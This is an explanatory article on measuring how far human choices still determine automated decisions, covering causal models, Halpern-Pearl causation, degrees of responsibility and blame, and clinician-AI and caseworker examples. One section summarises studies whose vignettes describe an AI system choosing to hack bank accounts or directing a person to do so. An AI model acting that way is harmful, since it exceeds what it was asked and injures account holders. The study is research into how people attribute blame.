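# Measuring how far human choices still determine the outcomes of automated decisions

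## What it means for a person to determine an automated decision

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes by itself, or one that it prepares and a person completes. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example of each. A spam filter removes messages from an inbox without anyone's approval, while a bank employee decides on a loan after reading an AI system's assessment of the customer's credit. The paper warns that people in the employee's position may lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp the computer's work, and may even follow its advice deliberately to reduce their own responsibility. The bank can then say that a person decided on every loan, even though its staff rarely departed from the computer's advice.

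The *outcome* of an automated decision is the decision or event whose causes are in question, such as a refused loan. *Human causal influence* is how far that outcome would differ if the person involved had chosen or judged differently. It is easily confused with whether a person took part, which is much easier to check. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, cites reports from active conflicts in which officers approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mostly to confirm a demographic characteristic. A check that looks only for human participation would find an officer behind every one of those approvals, however little the officer influenced the outcome.

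### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

To work out how an outcome would have differed, one first needs an account of what depends on what. Computer scientists write such accounts down as causal models, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains them with a forest fire. Three variables describe the situation. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not; MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match; FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the equation for FF is

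FF = max(L, MD)

and if the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is

FF = min(L, MD).

A causal model consists of variables and equations of this kind, with one equation for each variable the modeller wants to explain. The remaining circumstances (the weather, whatever drives the arsonist) go into background variables, whose values the modeller takes as given. The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. A dropped match can set FF to 1, but a forest fire started by a volcano doesn't cause a match to drop.

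An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To remove the match, we replace the equation for MD with MD = 0 and recompute FF. In a case where lightning struck and the arsonist also dropped a match, the result depends on whether the fire needed both. If either was enough, FF is still 1 and the forest burns anyway. If the fire needed both, FF falls to 0, and "Without the match, this forest would not have burned" is a true *counterfactual*, a statement about the same forest on the same night with one thing changed.

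Suppose a bank's automated system and an employee each judge whether to refuse a loan. Under the max rule, the bank refuses if either favours refusal. Under the min rule, it refuses only if both do. When both favour refusal, the employee could get the customer the loan by changing her mind under the min rule, but not under the max rule. When the system favours approval, her opinion decides the outcome under the max rule and has no effect under the min rule. Her influence depends on the rule and the case even if she is equally careful throughout, so it makes little sense to ask how much influence she has without specifying both.

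Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, on whose earlier work Halpern builds, sorts questions about causes into three levels. In terms of the bank they are:

- **Seeing**, written P(y | x): among loans on which the system recommended refusal, how often did the bank refuse?
- **Doing**, written P(y | do(x)): how often would the bank refuse if somebody set the recommendation to "refuse"?
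- **Imagining**, written P(y_x | x′, y′): the system recommended refusal and the bank refused this customer. Would it have refused her had the recommendation been to approve?

Answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Data on past loans, however many, are not enough by themselves to determine the effect of an intervention. Experiments can measure that effect, but they can't establish what would have happened to an individual customer under a different decision, because nobody can go back and treat the same customer the other way. That requires the equations, or at least some of their properties.

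Under Halpern's approach, whether one event caused another depends heavily on the choice of model. He accepts that two people with closely related models can reach opposite verdicts about the same event, and he counts this as a merit because they will then argue about which model fits the world better. As a warning, he describes a model of one man's lung cancer that has no variable for smoking, so nobody who uses it can conclude that smoking caused the cancer. An office could make the same mistake by modeling an official's signature and the outcome but leaving out the machine's recommendation. It would then find that the official fully determines the outcome.

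### Influence set apart from liability, blame and authority

People use "responsible" to mean several things, which no longer coincide once a machine is involved. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives an operator, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to what happens. Legal liability and moral responsibility are separate from both. Human causal influence, as defined above, belongs with causal responsibility.

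An operator's duties can exceed their influence in three ways, according to Douer and Meyer. The operator may have the duty but lack the authority to carry it out. The operator may have the authority, but the system may be too opaque for them to use that authority sensibly. Or the operator may have full authority to override the system and still have little effect on outcomes because of the odds in the task itself. If the system is nearly always right, a competent reviewer will seldom find anything to change. In all three situations, a court may still hold the operator fully liable. Douer and Meyer borrow the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people whom designers keep in a system and who take the blame when it fails.

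Causal influence matters to courts. In civil cases, Pearl notes, courts usually ask a counterfactual question: whether the injury would probably not have happened without the defendant's action. But liability also depends on duties and standards of proof, and legislators have their own tests for when a decision counts as human.

Blame depends on what a person knew. Halpern describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor caused the death, and the patient would have lived without the treatment. But the doctor may not be to blame if they didn't know the drug was dangerous for such patients, unless a doctor ought to have known. Conversely, an official who signs files without reading them may change none of the outcomes and deserve blame for that reason.

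The word "control" is also ambiguous. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that in military usage it often means a commander's authority to direct subordinates. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that are a foregone conclusion. People who want the sun to rise don't control the sunrise, even though it reliably happens. For the same reason, an official who wanted a claim refused, and then saw it refused, did not necessarily influence the decision. That depends on what would have happened if the official had wanted the claim approved. Philosophers who write about *meaningful human control* require more than influence. They say a system should respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its conduct should be traceable to a person who can answer for it (tracing).

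Even questions about causal influence alone divide into two kinds, and Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, use a banking scandal to show why. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one employee's unauthorised trades. A later inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Whether that resignation was justified is a *backward-looking* question, about one past event whose details an inquiry can establish. A designer of warning systems has a *forward-looking* question, about how much the staff using a given system will affect the outcomes of future cases on average. The answers can differ widely. Where most alarms are false, an employee who ignores one may well make no difference in a typical week but an enormous difference in the week of a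 real fraud. The two questions also call for different data, because a single past event supplies only one value for each variable, which is not enough to estimate a probability distribution.

### Gates and switches

A person's place in the process matters for both kinds of question. The usual terms are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that people apply "in the loop" to almost anything, from an annotator who labels training examples to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They replace the spatial image with a causal test of whether the process produces a decision if the person does nothing. The person is a *gate* if it does not, and a *switch* if it does but the person can stop, modify or override that decision.

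The difference is sharpest between levels 5 and 6 of the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux see a change in kind where the scale has one more increment of machine authority, because an approval requirement is a gate and a veto window is a switch. If the official goes home ill, the files pile up at level 5 and nobody receives a decision, while at level 6 every suggestion takes effect.

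When a person watches an automated decision, is satisfied and lets it pass, their causal role depends on whether the process needs their endorsement. Baum and Laux maintain that a person whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, however routine the sign-off has become, and is necessary for every outcome of the process. Where no sign-off is needed, the person is a switch, and watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the decision at hand. Baum and Laux still don't consider the watching pointless, because the person would have vetoed a bad decision. A switch is necessary only for the outcomes they actually alter.

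A person's control over a decision depends on when they review it. An auditor who reads decisions after they have taken effect can change only later ones. If the office holds decisions until the auditor has seen the batch, the auditor can still stop any of them, however long the wait. The same person can also be a gate for one decision and a switch for another. Baum and Laux give the example of an autonomous vehicle that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes and picks its own route unless the human objects. The human is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, but is too slow to be either when the car brakes in an emergency.

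A gate does not necessarily have more influence than a switch. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which applies this taxonomy, states that a gate that a person passes as a matter of routine supplies no oversight at all. Baum and Laux agree, and think a capable switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. Being a gate means that the outcome requires the person's act, but that act may not reflect the person's own judgment. Baum and Laux therefore add a second dimension to their scheme, because two people in identical causal positions may differ in whether they form their judgment independently of the system or through it. Their examples of judgment formed through the system, such as a surgeon who can see tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display, are subtler than copying, but copying raises the same difficulty in a form simple enough to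 measure.

### A benefits office with two caseworkers

Consider an invented benefits office that decides 1,000 claims a month. A system recommends refusing 200 of them and approving 800. A caseworker has the final say, and no decision issues without the caseworker's signature, so the caseworker is a gate. At the end of the month the record looks like this:

| | Caseworker refuses | Caseworker approves | Total |
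|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends refusal | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| System recommends approval | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Suppose that two different caseworkers would each leave this same record, claim for claim. The *independent caseworker* reads the files and makes up her own mind, so she would decide all 1,000 claims the same way without the recommendations. The *compliant caseworker* copies the recommendation on 980 claims. On the other 20, the ones where he disagreed with the recommendation, he would have made the same decision whatever the system recommended.

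If R is the recommendation on a claim, V the caseworker's own view and D the decision, then D = V for every claim the independent caseworker handles. For the compliant caseworker, D = R for 980 claims and D = V for 20. His behaviour resembles an extreme form of "automation bias", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The report cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for what they do.

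Suppose we take one of the 190 claims on which the system and the caseworker both favoured refusal, and change the recommendation to approval. The independent caseworker still refuses, but the compliant one approves. Now suppose we leave the recommendation alone and make the caseworker sign an approval instead. The claimant gets the money in both offices. The two caseworkers are therefore equally decisive if we measure whether the outcome depended on their decision, but almost at opposite ends of the scale if we measure what that decision depended on. Anyone building a measure of human influence has to choose which of these variables to vary, and that choice can change the result substantially.

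Nobody can tell from the records alone which caseworker the office employs. In 980 rows the recommendation and the decision match, either because the independent caseworker and the system read the evidence the same way or because the compliant caseworker copied the recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), on people who use AI advice, states the general rule that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision and the advice agree. The 20 disagreements are also consistent with either caseworker, because on those claims both would have held to their view whatever the system recommended.

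Collecting more months of the same data would not help. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that when the data never contain the combinations of values needed to tell causal models apart, the worst-case error about interventions has a lower bound that more observations do not reduce. To illustrate this, they trained neural networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers altered individual digits so that shape and colour no longer matched, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. In the benefits office, the missing combination is the same claim with the opposite recommendation. Ten years of monthly tables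 would not contain it, although an analyst might learn something if the system treated near-identical claims differently.

Researchers who study AI advice in the laboratory ask for a person's decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. Without both decisions, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), researchers cannot distinguish reliance on the AI from a result that would have happened anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used a procedure with more than one step. Caseworkers at the benefits office, by contrast, see the recommendation when they open the file, and the office keeps only the recommendation and the signature.

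## A committee vote: the degree of responsibility for one outcome

Even if the benefits office knew how its caseworker decides, it would still need a rule for judging his responsibility for one refused claim. The obvious candidate is the *but-for test* used by courts, under which an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern imagine eleven people who elect Mr. B over Mr. G by 11 votes to 0. If any one of them had switched, Mr. B would still have won 10–1. By the but-for test, nobody's vote caused his victory, even though he won because people voted for him.

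The test also goes wrong when one cause acts before another that would have produced the same outcome. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of an *actual cause* in 2001 that handles both cases. An actual cause is an event that helped bring about one particular outcome, whereas "smoking causes cancer" describes a general tendency. The analyst still applies the but-for test, but may do so in a *contingency*, a version of the case in which some other variables have changed. If five of Mr. B's voters switch, he wins only 6–5, and any of his six remaining voters could defeat him by switching too. Each of the eleven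 votes is a cause because each would decide the election in some contingency.

In a given model and given circumstances, the event X = x is an actual cause of the outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** The analyst can divide the model's variables into a group Z, which contains X and whatever carries its effect to the outcome, and a group W, which contains the rest. There must be some setting of W for which (a) changing X makes φ false, and (b) leaving X as it was keeps φ true, even if the analyst puts any of the variables in Z back to their actual values.
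- **AC3.** The event contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, "Suzy threw a rock and sneezed" would qualify as a cause.

Part (b) of AC2 excludes Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters only if Billy does, so his throw passes part (a). But the model should also include a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, and his rock didn't hit it. Part (b) requires the bottle to shatter in the contingency where Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and his rock still doesn't hit. The bottle doesn't shatter in that case, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's throw passes both parts in the contingency where Billy doesn't throw.

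Counterexamples led Halpern and Pearl to revise part (b) in 2005, and Halpern changed the definition again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In this version, the analyst may hold other variables only at their actual values, which rules out the contingency in which five voters switch. No single vote then causes an 11–0 victory, but any six votes together do, because it takes six switches to defeat Mr. B, so each voter is part of a cause. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any such definition is the right one, and that the best anybody can do is show that it is useful.

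### From causes to degrees

Under the 2001 definition every supporter of Mr. B is a cause of his victory, whether he wins 11–0 or 6–5. Chockler and Halpern wanted to distinguish the two elections, so they defined the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the least number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

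In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so k = 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k = 0 and each of the six voters in the majority scores 1, while the five who voted for Mr. G score 0. In a 1,001–0 election, each voter would score 1/501.

The scores are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 6 for the six winners of the close election and 11/6 for the eleven winners of the unanimous one. A voter in the majority scores 1 whether the result was 1–0 or 100–99, although most people would feel less responsible in the second case. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They mention the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members, as one way to distinguish a 1–0 result from a 100–99 one.

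The choice of 1/(k + 1) is also somewhat arbitrary. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2^k may sometimes fit intuition better, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election a responsibility of 1/32. He defends 1/(k + 1) by citing experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility in roughly this way. Later experiments suggest that people also consider how many different ways an act could have become decisive.

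A low score can be desirable in engineering. Chockler and Halpern point out that if no component has a high degree of responsibility for an outcome, the system can survive the failure of several components. Low scores are less desirable when somebody has to answer for the result. An office could require three officials to refuse each claim, even though one refusal would be enough. When all three refuse, each scores 1/3. American tort law often rejects this kind of dilution. Under a standard principle, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury.

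### One refused claim

We can now score a refusal from the benefits office, using one of the 190 claims on which the system recommended refusal and the caseworker refused. As before, D = V for the independent caseworker, and D = R for the compliant one on a claim like this.

| Degree of responsibility for the refusal | Independent caseworker | Compliant caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Signed decision (D) | 1 | 1 |
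| System's recommendation (R) | 0 | 1 |
| Caseworker's own view (V) | 1 | 0 |

Each signature scores 1 because changing it alone would reverse the refusal. The recommendation also scores 1 where the compliant caseworker copied it. In the independent caseworker's office, the recommendation appears in no equation that leads to the outcome, so it isn't a cause in any contingency.

An office that scored only signatures would therefore report the maximum for every decision, however its staff reached them, because a signature scores 1 whenever the decision can't take effect without it. The formula does identify rubber-stamping if we apply it to the caseworker's view or to the recommendation, but then we need to know the equation for D, which we can't get from the monthly records. The formula also doesn't divide responsibility for the refusal between the compliant caseworker and the machine. Each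 scores 1 because both were necessary steps in the same causal chain.

### Blame and blameworthiness

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the relevant facts, including how everybody voted. People seldom know that much when they act. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the *degree of blame* as the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given a set of beliefs:

blame = Σ Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in s),

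where the sum runs over every situation s that the agent considered possible. A voter who thinks that 11–0 and 6–5 are equally likely has a degree of blame for Mr. B's victory of ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1 = 7/12. In a firing squad of ten, where only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which, one marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the other nine have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

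If the outcome is simply the refusal, blame doesn't distinguish the two caseworkers. Each knows that the claim can't be refused without their signature, so each has a degree of blame of 1.

It can if the outcome is a *wrongful* refusal. Signing then causes the outcome only if the claimant was entitled to the money, and the caseworker's degree of blame equals the probability he gave to the claimant being entitled. But the more a compliant caseworker trusts the system, the lower that probability and the less blame he bears. If he trusts it completely, both are 0. We could avoid this by using the beliefs he ought to have had, which Chockler and Halpern allow, and which a lawyer would press for in the case of the doctor who never checked a patient's blood pressure. The number would then measure how far he fell short of a standard of care instead of how much his judgment influenced the outcome.

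Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, compares what an agent did with what the agent could have done instead. For an action a and an alternative a′, the first step is the rise in the probability of the bad outcome φ:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)).

The second step discounts δ if the alternative would have cost the agent more. With c for cost, the *degree of blameworthiness* relative to a′ is

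δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

and the overall degree is the largest value that any alternative gives. N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that the modeller chooses. A large N makes costs count for little. The discount is there because we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life.

The measure also assigns blameworthiness for each outcome separately. Suppose that six people will die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of 0.2. Costs aside, if he leaves the lever alone, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for each of the other five.

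In the office, suppose that when the system recommends refusal, it is wrong 5% of the time, and a caseworker who reads the file is wrong only 1% of the time. For the outcome "the office gets this claim wrong", copying has a δ of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 relative to reading. If reading takes 30 more units of effort than copying, the discount reduces this to 0.02 when N is 60 and to 0.038 when N is 600. Reading scores 0, because neither copying nor approving every claim would make an error less likely.

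So blameworthiness distinguishes the two caseworkers only if reading the files would reduce errors. If the system is as accurate as a careful reader, both score 0, even though one still decides and the other copies.

### Avoidable and inevitable errors

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula to a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They compare this with a system in which the person decides everything. They measure the blameworthiness of bringing in the AI by how much it raises the probability of a wrong decision, and reduce the blame to account for the savings.

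Qi and colleagues call an error *avoidable* if the person working alone would not have made it, and *inevitable* otherwise. The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible for avoidable errors. They are also responsible for inevitable errors that the AI didn't flag, while the person is responsible for those it did. Qi and colleagues admit that it may seem odd to hold the AI and the designer responsible for an unflagged inevitable error, since flagging the case would have changed nothing. They argue that a responsible AI should always consider asking for help. This is a standard of conduct, so the scheme departs somewhat from measuring causal influence.

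In Qi and colleagues' first example, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The agreement between the combined grades and the reference grates was 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They subtract this from 1 and report a degree of blameworthiness of 0.522. It's hard to see how that follows from their definition, because the figure isn't a difference between two probabilities of error and doesn't compare the mixed system with human graders working alone.

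The second example, which follows the definitions more closely, uses 5,863 chest X-rays. A simple neural network serves as the AI, and a stronger network, ResNet-18, stands in for the doctor. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.896 for the stand-in doctor alone and 0.831 for the combined system. Of the combined system's 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 inevitable, and the AI had flagged only 2 of the inevitable ones. Under the scheme's rules, the doctor would be responsible for those 2 errors. But no doctor took part, so the example can't show how a person behaves after seeing an AI's output.

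Suppose the AI flags a claim for human review and suggests refusal, and the compliant caseworker rubber-stamps the suggestion, although he would have approved the claim on his own. The resulting error is avoidable under the definitions because it would not have happened without the AI. Responsibility then goes to the AI and the designer of the flagging, even though the AI referred the claim to the caseworker and he accepted the refusal. The scheme works as intended only if people decide flagged cases as they would have without the AI.

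### How people assign causality

Ordinary judgment matters in practice because courts often rely on common sense about causes, though a formula that departs from it isn't necessarily wrong. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies, each with 50 to 160 participants from the UK and the US. The participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each one's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the outcome from 0 to 100. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one.

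In the second study, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself. The average ratings were:

| Story | Causal role: user | Causal role: AI | Likelihood of losses without user | Likelihood of losses without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |

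The first row is hard to explain with any measure built only on counterfactuals. Participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without the user and without the AI (the small difference was not statistically significant), yet they gave the user a much larger causal role. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give the user and the AI a degree of responsibility of 1 each. Carro and Lagnado suspect that participants thought the AI lacked the autonomy to refuse.

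The third study swapped the roles. When an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts and the person did it, the person's average causal rating was above 80 and the AI's was below 60. This story is the closest to the case of the compliant caseworker, who carries out what a machine proposes, and the ratings suggest that people would see him as more of a cause than the machine. When the AI only asked for money and the person chose hacking, the gap was far wider, with the person above 90 and the AI below 30. The comparison with a benefits office is loose, though, because all five studies used the same crime. They also recorded what people said about a story, which may differ from what they would decide on a jury.

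The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests. The user's ratings fell, while the AI's barely changed. In the fifth, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that executed it. When the user had only asked for money, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 in the second study, although the user had done the same thing in both. By contrast, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the user's request a score of 1 if it was necessary for the losses, however many links the causal chain contains.

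### The choice of variables

Other changes to a model do alter the score, and critics can fairly object that a number that depends on the modeller's choices is a poor basis for judging anybody. Suppose two voters both support Mr. B, one with a block of 8 votes and the other with a block of 3. If the model doesn't allow voters to split their blocks, the smaller voter could never have decided the election and scores 0. If it does, the larger voter might have split 4–4, which would have made the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter scores 1/2 even though the actual votes are the same. Halpern notes that the score would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had a single vote and the larger one had 1,000.

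Which failures count as causes also depends on which people the model includes. Halpern describes a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to treat Billy but forgets. The definition counts omissions as causes, so this doctor's failure to treat Billy is a cause of his continuing illness. If the modeller adds variables for the other 99 doctors, their failures to treat him also become causes, because any of them could have cured him.

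The same thing can happen in the benefits office if a modeller adds a variable for whether the compliant caseworker objects to a recommendation, and the decision follows the recommendation unless he does. When he copies a refusal without objecting, his silence now scores 1, because an objection would have changed the outcome. The earlier model had no variable for his silence. A switch who lets an automatic refusal pass would also score 1 for failing to veto it. On Baum and Laux's account, however, a switch who doesn't intervene makes no causal difference to that decision.

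Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock address the problem of the 99 doctors by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. The analyst may use a contingency only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. Doctors don't normally treat patients whom nobody has assigned to them, so the 99 no longer count as causes. Halpern concedes that this may give the modeller too much freedom, since a suitable ranking can remove any cause. He replies that psychologists have identified factors that shape what people treat as normal, including how often something happens, what morality requires and what people have agreed to do.

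These standards can conflict. If "normal" means frequent, the compliant caseworker's silence is not a cause, because he objects to only 20 recommendations in 1,000. If it means required by the office's rules, and they required him to object to this refusal, his silence scores 1.

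## A clinician and an AI treating a patient: dividing responsibility over many steps

A clinician and an AI treating a patient together can react to each other's decisions, unlike committee members who vote at the same moment. Suppose the patient has sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In each round the AI proposes a treatment, the clinician accepts it or orders another, and the patient gets better or worse. If the clinician had ordered something else in the first round, the AI might have made a different proposal in the second, and the clinician might have responded differently to that. To judge one decision, we have to work out how everybody would have reacted to a different one.

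### A model of agents who see only part of the situation

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study this problem in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, using the model named in the title, or Dec-POMDP for short. At each step, the situation is in some state, such as the patient's true condition, and every agent takes an action. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and actions. "Partially observable" means that the agents see only signs of the state, such as a blood pressure reading. "Decentralized" means that each agent acts on its own information. An agent's *information state* is whatever it bases its decision on, and its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each information state.

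Triantafyllou and his co-authors rewrite the process as a causal model so that they can ask what would have happened to this particular patient. Each equation in the model has a noise term that represents luck at that step. The analyst works out what an override in round 1 would have led to by keeping every noise term the same, changing that one action, and recomputing everything after it, including the agents' reactions.

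These reactions are a problem for the definitions of cause that work for a committee. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and will use the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. Undoing only the first poisoning doesn't save the victim, because the assassin would then use his second chance. The but-for test has to change both actions, so it counts "did not poison the water at the second chance" as part of the cause of death.

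The 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition handles this case but fails in another. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. The definition lets the analyst keep the poison in the wine while moving the antidote there, which saves the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

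Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that takes account of what each agent knew:

1. Find a set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome, with no action in the set that the analyst could leave out.
2. For each action in the set, compare the agent's information state in the real case with the one it would have had in the changed case.
3. If the two are the same, the action belongs to the cause. If they differ, it belongs to the contingency.

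The assassin's first poisoning is now the cause, and his restraint at the second chance is the contingency. The bodyguard's choice is no longer included because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

An agent's degree of responsibility, adapted from Chockler and Halpern, is the largest value of m/k across all causes, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. An agent can manipulate this score, lowering it by adopting a policy that would make more mistakes. For example, an assassin who would have poisoned the water only once scores 1, while one who would have tried again scores 1/2, because the second attempt adds an action to the contingency.

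The largest m/k also comes from a single cause, so it doesn't reflect how many causes an agent takes part in, even though that number is evidence of the agent's power over the outcome. Triantafyllou and his co-authors replace it with a weighted average of m/k over all combinations of cause and contingency, and leave the agent's own contingency actions out of k, so that both assassins score 1.

### A two-step treatment

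In a hypothetical case, a patient will survive only if she receives vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in each of two rounds of treatment. In both rounds the AI proposes ventilation, the clinician accepts, and the patient dies. The clinician's policy is to accept every proposal. The AI's policy is to propose ventilation unless the clinician has just overridden it, in which case it switches to vasopressors. Both can see whether the first treatment helped.

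There are three minimal ways to save her:

- The clinician overrides the AI in round 1. The AI then switches by itself.
- The AI proposes vasopressors in round 1 and again in round 2. It takes two changes because, without an override, the AI would go back to ventilation.
- The AI proposes vasopressors in round 1 and the clinician overrides it in round 2.

The last two both rely on a second-round action that an agent would take after seeing the patient improve. That information differs from the real case, so the second action is a contingency and the AI's first proposal is the cause. The degrees of responsibility for her death are:

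| Method | Clinician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest m/k | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average over causes, with each agent's best contingency | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average over all combinations of cause and contingency | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the bottom row, the three rescues give the clinician 1, 0 and 0, and the AI 0, 1 and 1/2. The clinician's score goes from twice the AI's to two-thirds of it, although the facts are the same. Averaging stops rewarding the AI for being ready to repeat its mistake, but it also lowers the clinician's score when the AI has more ways to save the patient, even though the clinician could still have saved her with one override.

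Another approach divides up a fixed total. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds to the probability of the bad outcome over every order in which the agents could join a group. They assume that agents outside the group do their best to prevent the outcome. In their example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and car 2 with a probability of 0.6. Their shares are

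car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The probability of a crash when both cars brake is 0.12, and the shares add up to the remaining 0.88, which was avoidable. Car 1 gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. In the two-step treatment, the clinician and the AI get 1/2 each because either could have saved the patient by acting well throughout.

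### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which two teams of two players bid cards for a prize in each round. They treated one team as the agents. For each game size from four to eight cards per player, they used 50 games that this team did not win.

Analysis of one five-card game that ended 0–0 found 19 combinations of cause and contingency. One agent could have won the game for its team by changing only its first card to either of two others. The other agent had three alternative cards, but each also required a later change. The largest m/k is therefore 1 for the first agent and 1/2 for the second, but the second agent's share of responsibility became the larger one as the averages included more combinations. The two-step treatment shows the same reversal.

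In most six-card games, where the agents take 12 actions between them, the Halpern-Pearl definition placed at least two actions in a cause when they belonged in a contingency by the researchers' standard. The but-for test did so for at least three. Correcting the definitions' departures from that standard changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the formula used. The researchers set the standard themselves, so these figures measure how much depends on the choice of definition. The card games can't show whether people would find the new verdicts fairer.

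### Effects that pass through the other agent

A degree of responsibility doesn't show how an action would have changed the outcome. Suppose the AI proposed ventilation, the clinician accepted, and the patient died. If the AI had proposed antibiotics, the clinician would have disagreed and ordered vasopressors, which would have saved her. Proposing antibiotics would therefore have had a large effect, even if antibiotics were no better for her than ventilation.

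Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, isolate the part of an effect that passes through the clinician by comparing three versions of the case:

1. The AI makes the alternative proposal, and the analyst notes everything the clinician then does.
2. Everything happens as it really did.
3. The AI acts as it really did throughout, but the clinician takes the actions noted in version 1.

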